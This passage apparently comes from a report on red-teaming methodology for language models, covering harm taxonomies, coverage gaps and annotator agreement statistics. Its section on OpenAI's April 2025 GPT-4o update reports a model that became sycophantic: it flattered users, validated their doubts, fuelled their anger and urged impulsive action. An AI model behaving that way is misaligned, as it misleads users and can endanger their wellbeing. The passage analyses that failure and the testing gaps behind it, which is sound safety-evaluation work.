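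Some of the statements also fit no better category. Google Shopping submitted 52% of the statements in the sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied, and its most common reason was promotional text over a product image. That breaks a shop's rules but doesn't obviously hurt anybody. Ranucci and colleagues suggest adding another facet, a mandatory field for the kind of rule, such as harm-based, commercial or procedural, so that platforms choose a harm category only when there is a harm.

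A red team doesn't face fines for its choice of label, so its reviewers may use "other" less defensively than platforms do. But they can still run into the same design flaw, because a label like "other harmful or inappropriate content" describes every case in the scheme. Wording it as "none of the categories above applies" would limit it to cases that fit no other category, and requiring a sentence about what happened would give the team a description of each one.

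### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tries too hard to please its user. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes a model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for users' mental health.

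OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before a release. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though they also included questions about topics such as suicide and health. Experts talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

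The automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

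By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a harm, but its release process had no specific test for it. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process.

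After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to that process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and treat behavioural problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release. The last promise matters as much as the new evaluations, because OpenAI was already extending its evaluations of hallucination and deception but had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. If sycophancy had been added on the same terms, a worrying result might not have required anyone to act.

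The post-mortem is a company's account of its own mistake and can't prove that a dedicated test would have caught the problem, but it does show that people can notice a failure before they have a label for it. Some testers felt something was off but had no agreed way to turn that feeling into a result that could be weighed against an A/B test.

### What users flag and red teams don't try

OpenAI said one reason for the oversight was that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and this use hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work. An older comparison in the *STAR* study suggests that red teams had neglected advice more generally.

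Weidinger and colleagues compared their own red-team dialogues with dialogues from an early Anthropic exercise and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and with conversations that real users had flagged for undesired system behaviour. They took at most 4,000 dialogues from each set. A language model converted each dialogue into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar dialogues got similar numbers. They then reduced the embeddings to points on a two-dimensional map and merged neighbouring groups until 20 clusters remained. Two reviewers named each cluster separately, and a third helped settle the two names they disagreed on.

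These five clusters show some of the largest differences:

| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, recommendation | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis, software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Unable to respond | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Help requests for malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
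| Number of dialogues | 3,165 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 |

The first row covers 954 of the users' conversations, compared with 20, 16 and 52 in the three red-team sets. The first three clusters together make up 49% of what users flagged and under 1% of what the red teams produced.

The 30% figure for bad advice reflects what users flagged, so it can't be read as a share of the harm chatbots were doing. A user may flag a dull restaurant recommendation that hurt no one. Users also flag only what bothers them. A scammer who asks for a fake bank message and gets a convincing one has no reason to complain, so malicious use would be rare in this data even if it were common.

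The datasets also come from different systems and were collected in different ways. Participants in *STAR* couldn't upload documents, which may help explain why they produced nothing in the image and software cluster. The embeddings may also have picked up differences in writing style. All of the red-team data dates from January 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how teams test current models. The comparison suggests that those red teams rarely had the kinds of conversation that ordinary users found unsatisfactory. Some of those users' conversations probably contained real harms that no tester was looking for.

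### Should testers follow categories or explore?

One response is to give testers fewer instructions. A tester who is free to follow up an odd reply can find an unseen failure by accident, while even a good statistical estimate of how many such failures remain wouldn't identify them. Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving specialists detailed instructions as starting points instead of strict requirements. The GPT-4o case also supports exploration, since the only warning before the release came from people who were simply talking to the model.

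But people left to explore don't spread out evenly. Rewarding every success can strengthen their habit of returning to easy targets. According to Weidinger and colleagues, testers in the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises had more open-ended instructions than those in *STAR*, but their dialogues still clustered in areas that the organisers hadn't described as key targets. Anthropic's testers concentrated on malicious requests, sexually explicit stories and crime. At DEF CON, the largest clusters were about model training and refusals, personal and financial data, and passwords.

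Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. Their figures only partly support this. The three largest clusters hold 52% of Anthropic's dialogues, 43% of DEF CON's and 56% of *STAR*'s, so by this rough measure *STAR*, the structured exercise, was the most concentrated. This was deliberate, because its instructions asked for attacks involving race, gender and medical topics. The structure let the researchers control where the dialogues clustered.

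That control is the best reason to use predefined categories. Some harms, such as pension fraud in Polish, are serious but so tedious to test for that few people would choose to do it. A list ensures that somebody does. With a list, the team also learns something about the model if 200 attempts at pension fraud all fail, whereas an exploratory exercise that finds no pension fraud may only mean that nobody tried. A team that repeats the same categories with the next model can also see whether it has improved.

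The GPT-4o case also illustrates another weakness of exploration, which is that a warning like "it felt off" is hard to act on. If testers feel uneasy about every update, a company can't block them all, and OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had raised similar concerns about updates that turned out to be fine. Testers can make such a warning more useful by saving a few of the conversations that bothered them and noting what those conversations have in common. A colleague can then try to reproduce the behaviour, and if it recurs, the team can start to define a new category.

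None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison of the two approaches. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets. A controlled experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers would give two groups of similar testers the same model and the same number of hours, but only one group would get a list of categories. Reviewers who didn't know which group had produced each transcript would then sort the failures by kind, and the researchers would count the kinds that only one group had found.

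Until somebody does this, it seems sensible to spend most of the budget on categories and reserve a fixed part for exploration. That part needs protection because open-ended work is the easiest to cut when an exercise runs late. Nobody knows the right proportion, but it should probably be larger for a new kind of product, where the list of categories comes mostly from older systems, than for a small update to a familiar one. However, developers can misjudge how small an update is, as OpenAI did when it expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle".

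### Building categories from the cases

Teams can also derive categories from the material itself. They collect transcripts, complaints or unsorted cases, group the similar ones, describe what each group shares, and test the description on new cases. The South Korean engineer who sorted forum posts about a social chatbot did the first part of this by hand. OpenAI similarly added sycophancy tests in 2025 after learning from reactions to the release what its list lacked.

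The simplest way to find a missing category is to look at what a scheme records as "other". For each decision, platforms must give the EU database a reason and the type of content they restricted. The types include text, image and video, but not "account". In late 2023, more than half of the statements from Facebook and Instagram therefore gave the type as "other", with a note that it was an account. Anyone who read the notes could see which category was missing, and researchers recommended that the database distinguish accounts from content. Two years later, the scheme still had no type for accounts, and Trujillo and colleagues found that "other" had risen to 75% of Facebook's statements and 86% of Instagram's, with the same note.

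The notes aren't always informative. Pinterest also gave "other" as the type for all its statements, and nearly all of its notes contained only the word "Pin", which can mean an image, a video or several other things. TikTok used "other" for only 8% of its statements but described those inconsistently. A red team that wants to learn from its residual category therefore has to specify what the notes should contain. A note like "Asked for an account number while posing as a bank" has enough detail to start a category, while "bad output" is too vague.

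With thousands of cases, software can do the first round of grouping, as it did in *STAR*, but it tends to group dialogues by subject. "Advice, recommendation" describes what the users were talking about, and the advice in those 954 conversations might have been false, dangerous, flattering or useless. Somebody has to read the transcripts to tell these failures apart. The same failure can also appear in several clusters. A sycophantic model might praise a bad business plan, a bad poem and a plan to stop taking medication, and grouping by subject would probably separate these cases.

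Reading a random sample works well for common failures. If 5% of a large pile of unsorted transcripts share a failure, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

For a failure in 0.5% of the transcripts, the chance falls to about 39%. A reader who sees such a failure only once may also take it for a fluke. Rare and severe harms, like the plague cases in Star's example, call instead for asking reviewers to mark any unsorted case that seems serious and then reading every marked case.

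When a team adds a category, it should also relabel any old unsorted cases that belong there. Suppose last year's red team put 30 sycophantic replies under "other". This year's team adds a category for sycophancy, tests the same unchanged model with the same prompts, and finds 30 again. Unless somebody relabels the old cases, the report will show sycophancy rising from zero to 30.

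## How agreement is measured and what the labelling record shows

Annotators label each transcript as harmful or safe, or assign it a category. A new category for sycophancy helps only if they apply it consistently. If one annotator calls praise for a bad poem sycophantic and another calls it polite, the number of replies counted as sycophantic depends on who read which transcript. Teams can check for this by giving several annotators the same transcripts and comparing their labels.

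### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high even when the annotators label at random. Suppose neither reads the transcripts, and each marks a random 10% as harmful. Both will say "harmful" for about 1% of transcripts (0.1 × 0.1) and "safe" for about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they will agree on about 82%. A teaching page from the University of York, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, gives a medical example in which two raters who each call 80% of cases "appropriate" would agree on 68% by chance.

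Agreement coefficients correct for this kind of luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters and unordered categories, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) recount in their review *Beyond kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the raw agreement. Expected agreement is what the two annotators would reach if each used the labels at the same rates but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often than that.

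Here are two pairs of annotators who each label 100 transcripts and agree on 90:

| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 5 | 45 |
| Both say safe | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first pair, each annotator marks 10 transcripts as harmful and 90 as safe, so expected agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second pair, each annotator marks 50 as harmful and 50 as safe, so expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

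*What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) cites a common rule of thumb that annotators should agree in at least 80% of cases or reach a kappa of at least 0.67. Some researchers ask for a kappa of 0.80 or more. The first pair easily passes the raw agreement threshold but fails the kappa threshold, so a team can make the same labels look good or bad by reporting only one of the two numbers.

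### Why rare harms lower kappa

Kappa falls when harm is rare, even if the annotators are just as careful. Suppose each of two annotators recognises 95% of harmful transcripts and 95% of safe ones, and they make their mistakes independently. Their raw agreement is 90.5% whatever the mix of transcripts, but their kappa isn't:

| Transcripts that are harmful | Transcripts each annotator marks harmful | Expected agreement | Kappa |
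|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 83% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 89% | 0.14 |

In the bottom row, 1,000 transcripts would include 10 harmful ones. Each annotator catches nine or ten of these but also wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 safe ones. Because the mistakes are independent, both annotators flag only two or three of the same safe transcripts, so most of the transcripts flagged by one are not flagged by the other.

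I think kappa gives a reasonable warning here, although some people conclude that it is unfair to rare categories. Most of the flagged transcripts are false alarms, which raw agreement doesn't show. In the first pair above, when one annotator says "harmful", the other agrees only half the time (5 of 10). In the second pair, the other agrees 90% of the time (45 of 50). This difference matters to red teams because they care mainly about the harmful transcripts. In a more extreme case, two annotators could each mark five transcripts as harmful and never choose the same one. They would still agree on 90 of 100, with a kappa of −0.05.

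Kappa is a poor way to compare annotators or definitions across different sets of transcripts. If a developer makes its chatbot safer, fewer attacks succeed, and kappa tends to fall even if the same people apply the same definitions just as well. A team that wants to know whether a new definition of fraud is clearer than the old one should try both on the same transcripts. It can also add harmful transcripts to the sample so that rare harms appear often enough to test, as long as it doesn't report the resulting kappa as the figure for the full set.

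### Three or more annotators

Fleiss's kappa applies the same formula to larger groups. Each transcript's score is the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three annotators split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the transcript scores 1/3. Observed agreement is the average of these scores. Expected agreement is calculated from how often the whole group used each label, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates.

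Suppose three annotators label 100 transcripts. All three label 10 "harmful" and 70 "safe". They split on the other 20, with the majority choosing "harmful" for 10 of them. Observed agreement is (80 × 1 + 20 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.87. Of the 300 labels, 60 (20%) are "harmful", so expected agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and Fleiss's kappa is 0.58.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

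When every disagreement counts equally, Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss's kappa. Alpha is more practical because it still works if some annotators skipped some transcripts, and it lets researchers treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, they might use the squared difference, so that a 3 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 0 against a 4 counts as 16. They could also give partial credit when one annotator chooses "fraud" and another chooses both "fraud" and "privacy".

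In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) argue that weighted coefficients such as alpha may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, but are even harder to interpret. The value of alpha depends on the chosen weights, and giving more credit for partial agreement can raise it even when the labels stay the same. Researchers who use weights should therefore publish them.

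### What merging categories does to the numbers

If annotators often confuse two categories, an obvious remedy is to merge them. This can't lower raw agreement, because two annotators who gave a transcript the same label before the merger still do afterwards. It can lower kappa, however, because it also makes chance agreement more likely.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 transcripts into fraud, privacy violations and safe. They agree on 40 frauds, 40 privacy violations and 10 safe transcripts. For the remaining ten, one says "fraud" and the other says "safe", with each annotator saying "fraud" five times. There are three ways to merge two of the categories:

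| Categories | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud / privacy / safe | 90% | 38.5% | 0.84 |
| Fraud or privacy / safe | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| Fraud / privacy or safe | 90% | 50.5% | 0.80 |
| Privacy / fraud or safe | 100% | 52% | 1.00 |

The first merger is the natural one, since it reduces the scheme to "harmful" and "safe". Kappa drops from 0.84 to 0.61 because the annotators were good at telling fraud from privacy violations, and that distinction no longer counts toward kappa. The last merger produces perfect agreement by putting fraudulent and safe transcripts in the same category, which would make the scheme useless to a red team.

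This example reflects a general result. Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that, apart from special cases such as perfect agreement, any table with three or more categories has some merger that raises kappa and another that lowers it. With three categories, the original kappa is a weighted average of the three kappas produced by merging two categories at a time. Unless those three are all equal, at least one must be above the original and one below. Warrens (2011) examines this relationship more generally in *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average*, and Warrens (2012) extended the result on mergers to larger groups of annotators in *A family of multi-rater kappas*.

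A team that redesigns its scheme to get a higher kappa may therefore end up with worse categories. It can learn more by calculating a separate kappa for each category against all the others combined. In the example, privacy scores 1.00, fraud 0.80 and safe 0.61, so the team can see that its definition of privacy is fine but that it needs a clearer line between fraud and safe. Warrens (2014) recommends category coefficients whenever there are three or more categories. In a chapter on annotation, Artstein warns that a single overall coefficient can hide differences between labels, cases and annotators.

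### How consistently librarians index

Librarians have studied this problem since the 1950s. An indexer reads a document and assigns it subject terms, usually from a fixed list, much as an annotator might assign several harm categories to a transcript. Indexers are trained professionals, and their documents are rarely as upsetting or ambiguous as red-team transcripts, so one might expect them to agree.

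Studies of indexers mostly use two measures. Hooper's formula divides the number of terms that both indexers chose by the number of different terms that either chose. Rolling's doubles the number of shared terms and divides it by the total number of terms the two indexers assigned. Suppose one annotator labels the bank message as fraud, privacy and impersonation, and another labels it as fraud and manipulation. They share one of four different labels, so Hooper's measure is 1/4 = 25%, while Rolling's is 2/5 = 40%. Rolling's is higher unless the two people agree completely or not at all, and neither formula corrects for agreement that would occur by chance.

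Markey's 1984 review of 57 studies, cited in *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016), found that consistency ranged from 4% to 84%. Only 18 of the studies found consistency above 50%.

Some of the best evidence comes from articles that a database has indexed twice by mistake, because the indexers didn't know they were being tested. Funk and Reid found 760 such articles in the medical database MEDLINE in 1983. According to figures in *12 years on*, an article about the database's indexing software, the indexers were 75% consistent on "check tags", a short list of routine labels such as "human" and "female", but only 48% consistent on main subject headings. Leininger (2000), in *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, found a similar 66% for check tags in 60 psychology records, or 77% by Rolling's formula. People agree more when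 they answer the same few routine questions about every document than when they choose from a long list. This is an argument for giving each facet only a handful of values, although the benefit wouldn't extend to a facet with 50 kinds of harm.

Consistency is lower still when the indexers work for different organisations. Tonta (1991), in *A Study of Indexing Consistency*, compared the subject headings that the Library of Congress and the British Library had given to the same 82 books on library science. Both used the Library of Congress's list, but their headings matched exactly only 16% of the time, or 36% if partial matches counted. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing consistency*, compared two organisations that shared a thesaurus and found consistency of 24% in one sample and 45% in the other. They attributed the differences partly to policy, such as how deeply each organisation indexed,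 and partly to a very specific vocabulary. Two red teams that adopt the same published harm taxonomy could easily have the same problem if each writes its own instructions for using it.

An average agreement score can also be far from the score of almost every individual document. Sievert and Andrews (1991), in *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts*, found that the indexing of duplicate records matched completely in almost half of cases and didn't match at all in almost half. The database used few terms per document and a small vocabulary, which left little room for partial matches. A harm scheme that allows only one label per transcript leaves no room for them. Its agreement figure alone doesn't show whether annotators disagree a little on every kind of case or completely on a few kinds.

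*Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, by Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues, offers the clearest warning for red teams. The researchers found 97 pairs of duplicate records in a database of Latin American and Caribbean health literature to which almost 600 libraries contribute. Average consistency across all terms was 32% by Hooper's formula and 43% by Rolling's. Consistency for optional secondary terms appeared higher, at 50% by Hooper's formula, but the researchers had counted the 43 pairs in which neither indexer used any secondary terms as full agreement. In the other 54 pairs, consistency was 9.5%.

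Counting empty boxes can inflate agreement when annotators can tick any of 15 harm categories, because they leave most boxes empty for most transcripts. If one annotator ticks only "fraud" and the other ticks only "privacy", they still agree on 13 of the 15 boxes, or 87%, although they have no label in common. A team should check whether a published agreement figure includes the empty boxes before trusting it.

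### More labels, less agreement

Golub and colleagues identify two main reasons why indexers disagree. One is the size of the vocabulary, since two people are less likely to pick the same term when there are more to choose from. The other is how many terms they assign and how specific those terms are. Indexers tend to choose the same first term for a document's main subject and then diverge as they add more.

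Recording every harm that applies to a transcript can therefore lower measured agreement. Two annotators might both put "fraud" first for the bank message. If they stop there, they agree completely. If one adds privacy and impersonation while the other adds manipulation and economic harm, their consistency falls to one shared label out of five, or 20%, even though they were just as careful and the longer lists contain more information. A team can ask annotators to mark one main label, then report agreement on that label separately from agreement on the full list.

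Bayerl and Paul examined a wider range of possible causes by combining 346 agreement figures from 96 studies in which people annotated language, for example by marking which sense of a word a writer meant. Raw agreement averaged 81% and ranged from 13% to 100%. It tended to be lower in schemes with more categories, though the relationship was weak but statistically significant. Raw percentages include agreement by chance, which is less likely with more categories, so this may explain some of the decline.

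Training made a larger difference. Annotators with intensive training averaged 86%, compared with 75% for those with a little and 70% for those with none. Studies that trained people thoroughly may also have had clearer instructions, so training may not explain the whole difference. Experts and novices both averaged 81%. The novices were generally linguistics students rather than complete beginners, but the result suggests that a team shouldn't assume experts will agree just because they know the subject.

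Reported agreement also depends on how researchers calculate it. Studies that averaged over pairs of annotators reported 81% agreement, and those that required all annotators to agree reported 62%. The studies differed in other ways, but part of the gap arises because a whole group is less likely to agree than any two of its members. To interpret a figure such as "80% agreement", readers need to know the number of annotators and how agreement was calculated.

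This work provides little evidence about whether the labels are right. Golub and colleagues point out that indexing can be consistently wrong. If a red team trained its annotators to label every message that mentions a bank as fraud, they would probably reach a kappa close to 1 while mislabelling legitimate payment reminders. High agreement therefore can't show that the labels are correct, although low agreement does show that some must be wrong if each case has one correct answer.

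### Agreement on whether an attack succeeded

The early Anthropic exercise that produced the twenty tags also measured how well people agree about red-team transcripts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the US. After each conversation, the attacker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the system say something bad. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as "harmful".

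They then drew a random sample of 1,000 attacks, half against a model only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and half against a model trained with human feedback. Three reviewers rated each transcript on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers together was 0.32. When they reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), kappa rose to 0.49. Without the attacker's rating, it reached at most 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues describe this as "poor to fair agreement on what constitutes a successful attack".

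The lowest of these figures probably exaggerates the problem. Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as the same level of disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4, yet two people who choose 3 and 4 may well agree that an attack worked and differ only about how well. Merging the scale points removed many of these small differences, which raised kappa in this case. A weighted alpha would have shown how much of the disagreement was serious while keeping the finer ratings.

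Even a kappa of 0.49 is low, and the rarity of successful attacks doesn't seem to explain it. Attackers reported success about 35% of the time across the full dataset. If the same share applied to the sample and to the reviewers, the agreement expected by chance would be about 55%, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed on whether an attack had worked about 77% of the time. The models are long out of date, but newer models don't remove the difficulty, which comes from people reading transcripts under a vague instruction.

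These coefficients measure agreement on success, not on the type of harm. To record the type of harm, reviewers gave each transcript up to two of the 20 tags, which allows 210 answers (20 single tags and 190 pairs). The limit of two can create disagreement even between reviewers who see a case the same way. Suppose a chatbot writes a racist threat for a user to send to a colleague. This could count as "Discrimination & injustice", "Hate speech & offensive language", "Violence & incitement" and "Bullying & harassment", which were four of the five most common tags. Two reviewers who think all four apply must each leave two out. If they choose at random, they will pick the same pair one time in six and have no tag in common one time in six. Their average consistency by Hooper's formula would be 39%.

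"Other" was also a common tag, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that a fixed list was unlikely to be comprehensive. Two reviewers who both choose "other" count as agreeing, although one may be thinking of bad medical advice and the other of a racist threat they couldn't pick a tag for. A residual category can therefore increase measured agreement even when reviewers have different harms in mind.

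### Expert labels and crowd labels

With three reviewers per transcript, it is hard to tell a case that divides people from one where somebody made a mistake. In the part of the data that *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes in most detail, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same rating, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

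Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. Each answer could be "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made the rater's overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Every conversation also had a label from an in-house trust and safety expert, and a group of five experts checked that label.

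The expert and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. In a set of 350, the crowd's majority therefore labelled about 91 fewer conversations unsafe than the expert did.

The gap is more surprising because a rater's answers were combined into "unsafe" if the rater objected on any one of many grounds. Even so, the majority of raters often found nothing wrong with replies that the expert considered unsafe. The experts wrote the rating guidelines and may have applied a stricter policy than the crowd had in mind, so the gap doesn't prove that the expert was right.

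Raw agreement of 66% also corresponds to a low kappa. The researchers chose the conversations so that about half carried an unsafe label. If the expert labels were split evenly, the crowd's majority must have marked 24% as unsafe. Agreement expected by chance would then be 50%, and kappa would be about 0.32, though the true figure depends on the exact split.

A related experiment shows how small panels can hide disagreement. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues had 40 people in India and the US rate each of 990 chatbot conversations. For around a quarter of the conversations, between 15 and 25 people voted on each side. Three raters picked at random from the 40 would all have agreed on one of these conversations between 23% and 28% of the time. With only three raters per conversation, about 60 of these roughly 250 conversations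 would therefore have looked unanimous.

The researchers repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. People who can't reproduce their own labels are unlikely to match anyone else's very closely, so giving each annotator a few transcripts twice is worthwhile.

A panel drawn entirely from one group could have a high kappa and still disagree with raters outside that group. Goyal and colleagues, cited in the *DICES* paper, found that African American and LGBTQ raters gave comments significantly different toxicity ratings from people in neither group. Whether such differences are errors or legitimate points of view is a separate question from how to measure them.

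### Agreement on the category

Annotators can agree that a transcript is harmful without agreeing on why. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a chatbot's reply unsafe, 20 because of bias, 20 because of misinformation and 20 because of dangerous advice. For each harm, 80% of raters answered "no", so a red team that takes a majority vote within each category would record no harm. If it first took a majority vote on whether the reply was safe, it would record a harmful reply with no category.

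More recent work suggests that choosing categories remains difficult, although much of it compares language models instead of people. The three models that labelled the GuardZoo benchmark in 2026 disagreed on 38% of its samples. Since a sample could have several labels, some of these disagreements may involve only one extra label. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

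The guardrail Qwen3Guard-4B was much better at detecting harm in GuardZoo than at identifying its category, but it wasn't especially good at either. Its 77% accuracy in telling safe from unsafe corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.54 against the benchmark's labels.

Agreement on categories is sometimes high because reviewers check existing labels, which is easier than choosing their own. SALAD-Bench's reviewers approved nearly all the labels they checked, but they might have accepted any of its three financial categories for the bank message. Two people choosing independently among those three would agree only a third of the time if they picked at random. Independent labelling is therefore needed to show whether another annotator would produce the same counts, since checking existing labels only shows whether they are acceptable.

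A scheme's overall agreement can also seem acceptable when annotators hardly agree on one of its most frequently used categories. This could easily happen with the EU's catch-all category, since the researcher who compared her own labels with GPT-4.1's disagreed with most of the model's uses of it. Teams should therefore publish the agreement for each category and the number of cases it is based on.

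## What disagreement between annotators means

A low agreement coefficient shows that annotators disagree but not why. Suppose three annotators disagree over a clumsy version of the bank message. One may have clicked the wrong box. Another may be unsure whether "fraud" includes an attempt that fools nobody. The third may understand the definition but think that such an obvious fake harms no one.

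*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement between annotators to operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Training and quality checks reduce operational failures, which are annotators' slips, and a clearer definition resolves policy ambiguity. Value pluralism is a real difference in what people find harmful, so it requires a decision about whose view counts.

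### A test for each cause

A team can find slips by giving annotators some of the same transcripts again a few weeks later. Annotators who change their answers probably misread something or never had a firm view. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks alongside the usual agreement measures and notes that its authors knew of no earlier hate speech project that had used them.

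Relabelling doesn't catch mistakes that people make consistently. Oesterling and colleagues found such mistakes in the DICES ratings of chatbot conversations. For each annotator, they fitted a few simple rules that predicted the person's labels from features of the conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". They compared these rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some annotators had marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. These annotators would probably label them the same way a month later. A few test transcripts with a hateful user and a blameless chatbot would expose the misunderstanding.

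A team also shouldn't identify careless annotators only by how often they disagree with everyone else, because that would remove people with unusual but considered views. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) also checked for rushing and repeated answers, and inspected suspicious cases by hand before excluding 31 annotators.

A team can test whether a definition is unclear by rewriting it and seeing whether agreement rises. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with 400 tweets, annotators agreed more when they had specific criteria for toxic language. However, labels made without the criteria matched each other better than they matched labels made with the criteria. The criteria apparently changed what people were judging as well as how consistently they judged it.

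Agreement can also rise through practice. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a project in Myanmar in which pairs of annotators labelled the same posts independently. Their average agreement rose from 69% to 93% by the fourth round. A team that tests a new definition should therefore have some annotators continue with the old one for comparison.

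If people give consistent answers under a clear definition and still disagree with each other, the team can have groups with different experiences rate the same transcripts. A difference between groups suggests that the disagreement isn't random. But finding no difference proves little, because people can differ for reasons unrelated to their age, sex or race. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes psychiatrists who did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their different professional frameworks, not demographics.

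### A story that contains a stereotype

Annotators in the *STAR* red-teaming study disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes "promotes" them. One story was about two Asian girls who overcome prejudice. An annotator thought it probably didn't break the rule because it encouraged people to stand up to discrimination.

Suppose 100 annotators are asked whether a story breaks a rule, and 40 say yes. A month later, five of them change their answer to no and five others change theirs to yes. Slips and indecision therefore explain some of the disagreement, but 40 annotators still say the story breaks the rule.

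The team then adds that a story promotes a stereotype only if the narrator or the plot presents it as true. The number of annotators who say this story promotes one falls to 24, so much of the disagreement was over the meaning of "promotes". Those 24 include 15 of the Asian annotators (60%) and 9 of the others (12%). Perhaps the Asian annotators noticed that both girls are quiet and brilliant at maths, which other readers took for harmless detail.

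The team also took a side when it wrote the new definition. It could have ruled that any stereotype counts unless the story contradicts it, which might have raised agreement just as much, but with most people answering "broken". Oesterling and colleagues warn that ambiguity is hard to separate from a difference in values, because clarifying a rule often means making a moral choice. It helps to ask annotators both whether the story breaks the rule and whether they find it harmful. An annotator who finds the story harmful but says it doesn't break the rule understands the rule and disagrees with it.

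### Categories too vague to use

Vague definitions also affect red teamers, who need to know what they are trying to make a system do. In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed US government partner held a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. One aim was to assess AI 600-1, a framework of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

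*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in an online exercise with 457 participants and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked office software and other AI systems from four owners, using six risk categories, and assessed how useful each category was for red teaming.

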